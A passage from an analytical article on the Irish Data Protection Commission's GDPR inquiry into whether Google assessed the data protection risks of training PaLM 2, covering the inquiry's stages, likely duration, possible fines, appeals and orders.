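Finally, Google might have relied on an assessment of an earlier model, such as LaMDA, if the two were similar enough. But the CNIL expects controllers to revise an assessment as the processing and its risks change, and to consider each source of data as well as the whole set. The more new data and uses PaLM 2 had, the less of it an earlier assessment could cover. If Google had reused most of an older dataset and assessed only what was new, it would have a reasonable defence, provided the original assessment was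 adequate and covered the kinds of products Google later built on PaLM 2.

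## Where the inquiry stands and what it could lead to

According to the Data Protection Commission's (DPC) annual report for 2024, the DPC sent Google a notice with a range of queries in the PaLM 2 inquiry in September of that year, Google made submissions in October, and the DPC was still gathering information at the end of December. In the report, the DPC also described the case as an own-volition inquiry, which it had not done in its original announcement. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a later step, such as a draft decision or a finding, or of the DPC dropping the case.

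The DPC issued ten final decisions in 2025, and none concerned Google. The inquiries chapter of its 2025 annual report does not mention PaLM 2 either. But the chapter describes only eight of the 87 inquiries open at the end of that year, mostly ones that had just started or had reached a new stage. Most likely, the Google inquiry was still open and had not reached a new stage.

It is hard to infer much more. It seems unlikely that Google received one of the 92 provisional decisions the DPC issued in 2025. The DPC did not name them all, but it did report one against Meta in a less prominent case. The litigation chapter lists eleven cases, none about PaLM 2, but it covers only judgments and orders, so a challenge awaiting a hearing might not appear. The DPC's September 2026 announcement about its AI work does not mention the inquiry either, but it was about supervision, not formal inquiries.

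### The stages ahead

Once the DPC has enough information, it usually puts its view of the case to the company in writing. It may start with a statement of issues, which sets out the facts it has established and the questions it still has to decide. The Central Bank of Ireland received one in September 2025, almost two years after the DPC opened an inquiry into a data breach there. A preliminary draft decision also gives the DPC's legal analysis and provisional findings. Google would be able to respond before the DPC settled on its position.

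Companies can go to court even at this stage, though it may not help them. In October 2025 the DPC issued a preliminary draft decision against Meta over a user's 2018 request for his data, and Meta asked the High Court to review it. The court refused in May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026), which put the proposed fines at up to €430 million.

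The DPC then sends a draft decision to the other European regulators concerned, under Article 60 of the GDPR. If none of them raises a "relevant and reasoned objection", the law treats them as agreeing and the DPC can adopt the decision. In each of the four large cross-border inquiries that the DPC finished in 2024, no regulator objected and the final decision came about three months after the draft.

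If a regulator objects, the DPC can amend its draft, as it did in 2025 in a case about a OneDrive account that Microsoft had deleted. Otherwise it must refer the dispute to the EDPB, which makes a binding decision under Article 65.

An objection is quite possible in the PaLM 2 case. If the DPC concluded that Google had not needed an assessment, France's CNIL would have an obvious reason to object, because it says that developing a foundation model with personal data requires one. The EDPB might then have to rule on a question it left out of its 2024 opinion on AI models.

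Other regulators could also try to widen the inquiry. In 2022 the EDPB told the DPC to carry out new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data, and the DPC sued, arguing that the EDPB had no such power. The EU's General Court ruled against the DPC in January 2025, holding that regulators can object to the scope of an investigation and that the EDPB can order the lead regulator to extend it. A regulator could therefore object that the DPC should also have examined whether Google had a legal basis for training PaLM 2. The DPC could reply that the earlier cases began with complaints, whereas it chose the scope of this one itself, but it is unclear whether that difference would matter.

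A dispute at the EDPB can lead to more litigation. Business Recorder's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the EU's top court backed WhatsApp's bid to challenge a €225 million fine, which the DPC had increased after the EDPB intervened. Google might bring a similar challenge if the EDPB changed the outcome of its case.

### How long it could take

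The DPC's inquiry into Google's location data is the closest guide to how long the PaLM 2 inquiry could take. The DPC opened it in February 2020, after complaints from consumer groups, and announced its decision on 21 September 2026. It found infringements in three features, including an account setting that records what people do on Google's services and an opt-in history of where they have been. The findings concerned lawfulness, fairness, transparency, accountability and how long Google kept the data. They covered Google's conduct only up to February 2020, more than six and a half years before the decision. The Irish Times reported that Google challenged the €403 million in fines in November.

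At the same pace, the DPC would decide the PaLM 2 case in the spring of 2031. The location inquiry was much broader, so that may be too pessimistic. But some of the DPC's narrower inquiries have been almost as slow:

| Inquiry | Main question | Opened | Decided | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, stored passwords | Security and reporting of breaches | April 2019 | September 2024 | 5 years 5 months |
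| LinkedIn, advertising | Legal basis, fairness and transparency | August 2018 | October 2024 | 6 years 2 months |
| Meta, stolen login tokens | Whether Meta reported a breach properly | October 2018 | December 2024 | 6 years 2 months |
| Google, location data | Lawfulness, transparency and retention | February 2020 | September 2026 | 6 years 7 months |

The third case is the most discouraging comparison because, like the PaLM 2 inquiry, it dealt with a single article of the GDPR. The DPC's inquiry into Google's advertising auctions has also been slow. The DPC opened it in May 2019, and MLex's *Irish Google adtech probe draft conclusion due in early 2026, official says* reported that a commissioner did not expect even preliminary conclusions until the first quarter of 2026.

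There are also reasons to expect a faster decision. All of these inquiries began in the first two years of the GDPR, when the DPC had little experience of such cases. Its staff had grown to 295 by the end of 2025. It finished the Instagram inquiry in about two years. The PaLM 2 inquiry has already lasted longer, so a decision at any time from 2027 to the early 2030s seems plausible.

A new EU regulation on GDPR procedure probably won't speed up the inquiry. It will normally give lead regulators 15 months to produce a draft decision in a cross-border investigation, with up to 12 more in complex cases. But it applies only from April 2027, and its deadlines are meant for new investigations, not those already under way.

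### No infringement, a reprimand or a fine

The DPC's ten final decisions in 2025 give some idea of the range of outcomes. It found no infringement in two. In four it issued a reprimand, a formal statement that an organisation broke the law, but no fine. It imposed fines in the other four, from €98,000 for the University of Limerick to €530 million for TikTok.

All six decisions without a fine came from complaints by individuals, often about how a company responded to a request for their data. The four fines all came from larger inquiries into an organisation's general practices, and the PaLM 2 case is an inquiry of this kind. Four decisions are too few to prove much, but they suggest that Google should expect a fine if the DPC finds a clear breach.

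Under Article 83(4) of the GDPR, the maximum fine for a breach of Article 35 is €10 million or 2% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Some press coverage of the inquiry gave the maximum as 4% of turnover, which is the limit for other infringements, such as processing data without a legal basis.

The ceiling is based on the turnover of the whole corporate group, not just Google Ireland. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so the ceiling would currently be about $8 billion. The calculation uses turnover from the year before the decision, so the ceiling will rise if Alphabet keeps growing during the inquiry.

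The GDPR requires fines to be proportionate, so the $8 billion figure is not a forecast. Regulators have to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate, and what the company did about it afterwards.

The DPC's decisions on the theft of Facebook users' login tokens are a better guide, because the articles that Meta broke fall under the same 2% ceiling. The breach affected about 29 million users, about 2.8 million of them in the European Economic Area. The DPC fined Meta €8 million for leaving information out of its report on the breach and €3 million for keeping poor internal records of it. It imposed two further fines, of €130 million and €110 million, because Meta had failed to build adequate protection into the design of its systems. The 2% ceiling for Meta at the time was more than €2 billion.

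A missing impact assessment falls between these. It is partly a documentation failure, like the breach report, but an assessment is also supposed to change how a company designs its processing. A fine in the tens or low hundreds of millions of euros would fit these cases better than one in the billions. The fine could be smaller if Google did an assessment but finished it late or left it incomplete.

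Google's behaviour during the inquiry could also affect the size of any fine. The City of Dublin Education and Training Board, which had exposed student grant applicants' data, accepted the DPC's draft findings, apologised, and improved its security without waiting for an order. The DPC then fined it €125,000, substantially less than the range it had first proposed. Google would find it harder to earn a similar reduction while arguing that it had no duty to assess PaLM 2.

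### Why a fine might go unpaid for years

A court must confirm a DPC fine before the DPC can collect it, and the money then goes to the Irish treasury. Confirmation can be quick if the organisation does not contest the fine. The education board's case took six months, and its €125,000 fine was the only one the DPC collected in 2025.

Since 2018 the DPC has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies and public bodies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Meta, LinkedIn and TikTok have all appealed against large fines, which they do not have to pay while the appeals continue.

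The rules for these appeals are still unsettled. LinkedIn is contesting a €310 million fine from October 2024, and the High Court first had to decide what kind of appeal the law allows. According to Irish Legal News' *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision*, the court ruled that an appeal under section 142 of the Data Protection Act covers only the decision to impose a fine, not the finding of infringement, and that it relies on the record of the DPC's case, though new evidence may be allowed. The Supreme Court has since agreed to hear an appeal on those issues (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge*, 2026).

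Google's strongest arguments may be that it had no duty to assess PaLM 2, or that Google Ireland was not the controller. Both concern infringement, not the size of a fine, so if the High Court's reading stands, Google would have to make them in an appeal under section 150. Judges may not have the same freedom to overrule the regulator in that appeal as in an appeal against a fine. If courts mostly stick to the record, Google also has more reason to give the DPC its evidence now than to save it for a judge.

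### What an order could do about an old model

The DPC can also order a company to change its practices, and such an order can take effect well before the company pays a fine. Instagram and TikTok both appealed decisions on children's data, but the orders in those decisions stayed in force, and children's accounts are now private by default.

An appeal can delay or change the DPC's orders. The DPC told TikTok to stop transferring European users' data to China unless it complied with the GDPR within six months. TikTok argued that this would force it to relocate thousands of staff and spend billions of dollars. In November 2025 the High Court suspended the orders until the appeal, on condition that TikTok told users more about the transfers. The DPC appealed against the suspension. By June 2026 it was reconsidering the ban itself after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection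 Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

It is hard to find a useful order for the DPC to make about PaLM 2. Telling Google to stop running the model would change little, because Google has already replaced it. Google could write an impact assessment now, but it would be too late to guide the 2023 decisions about what data to collect and how to train the model. The DPC sometimes decides that an order is unnecessary, as it did with the University of Limerick, which had already fixed its security problems. It might decide the same here if Google could show that it had properly assessed its later models.

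An order would have more effect if Google still keeps the PaLM 2 training data, because storage is also processing. The DPC could then require Google to assess the risks of keeping the data, or to remove some of it. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB mentions deleting a dataset or even a whole model as possible remedies when a company has developed a model unlawfully. Deletion would be harder to justify here, because a missing assessment does not by itself prove that the training had no legal basis. Deletion would also be irreversible, which would strengthen Google's case if it asked a court to suspend the order, as TikTok did.

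Gemini matters more, but this inquiry concerns the development of PaLM 2. If Google reused the same data for Gemini, the DPC might be able to issue an order covering that continued use. If it did not, the DPC would probably have to open a separate inquiry or persuade Google through its supervision work. Even a reprimand alone could help the DPC persuade Google. A final decision that PaLM 2 needed an assessment before Google collected the data would make it much harder for Google, or any other developer with its European base in Ireland, to argue that a newer and larger model did not need one.
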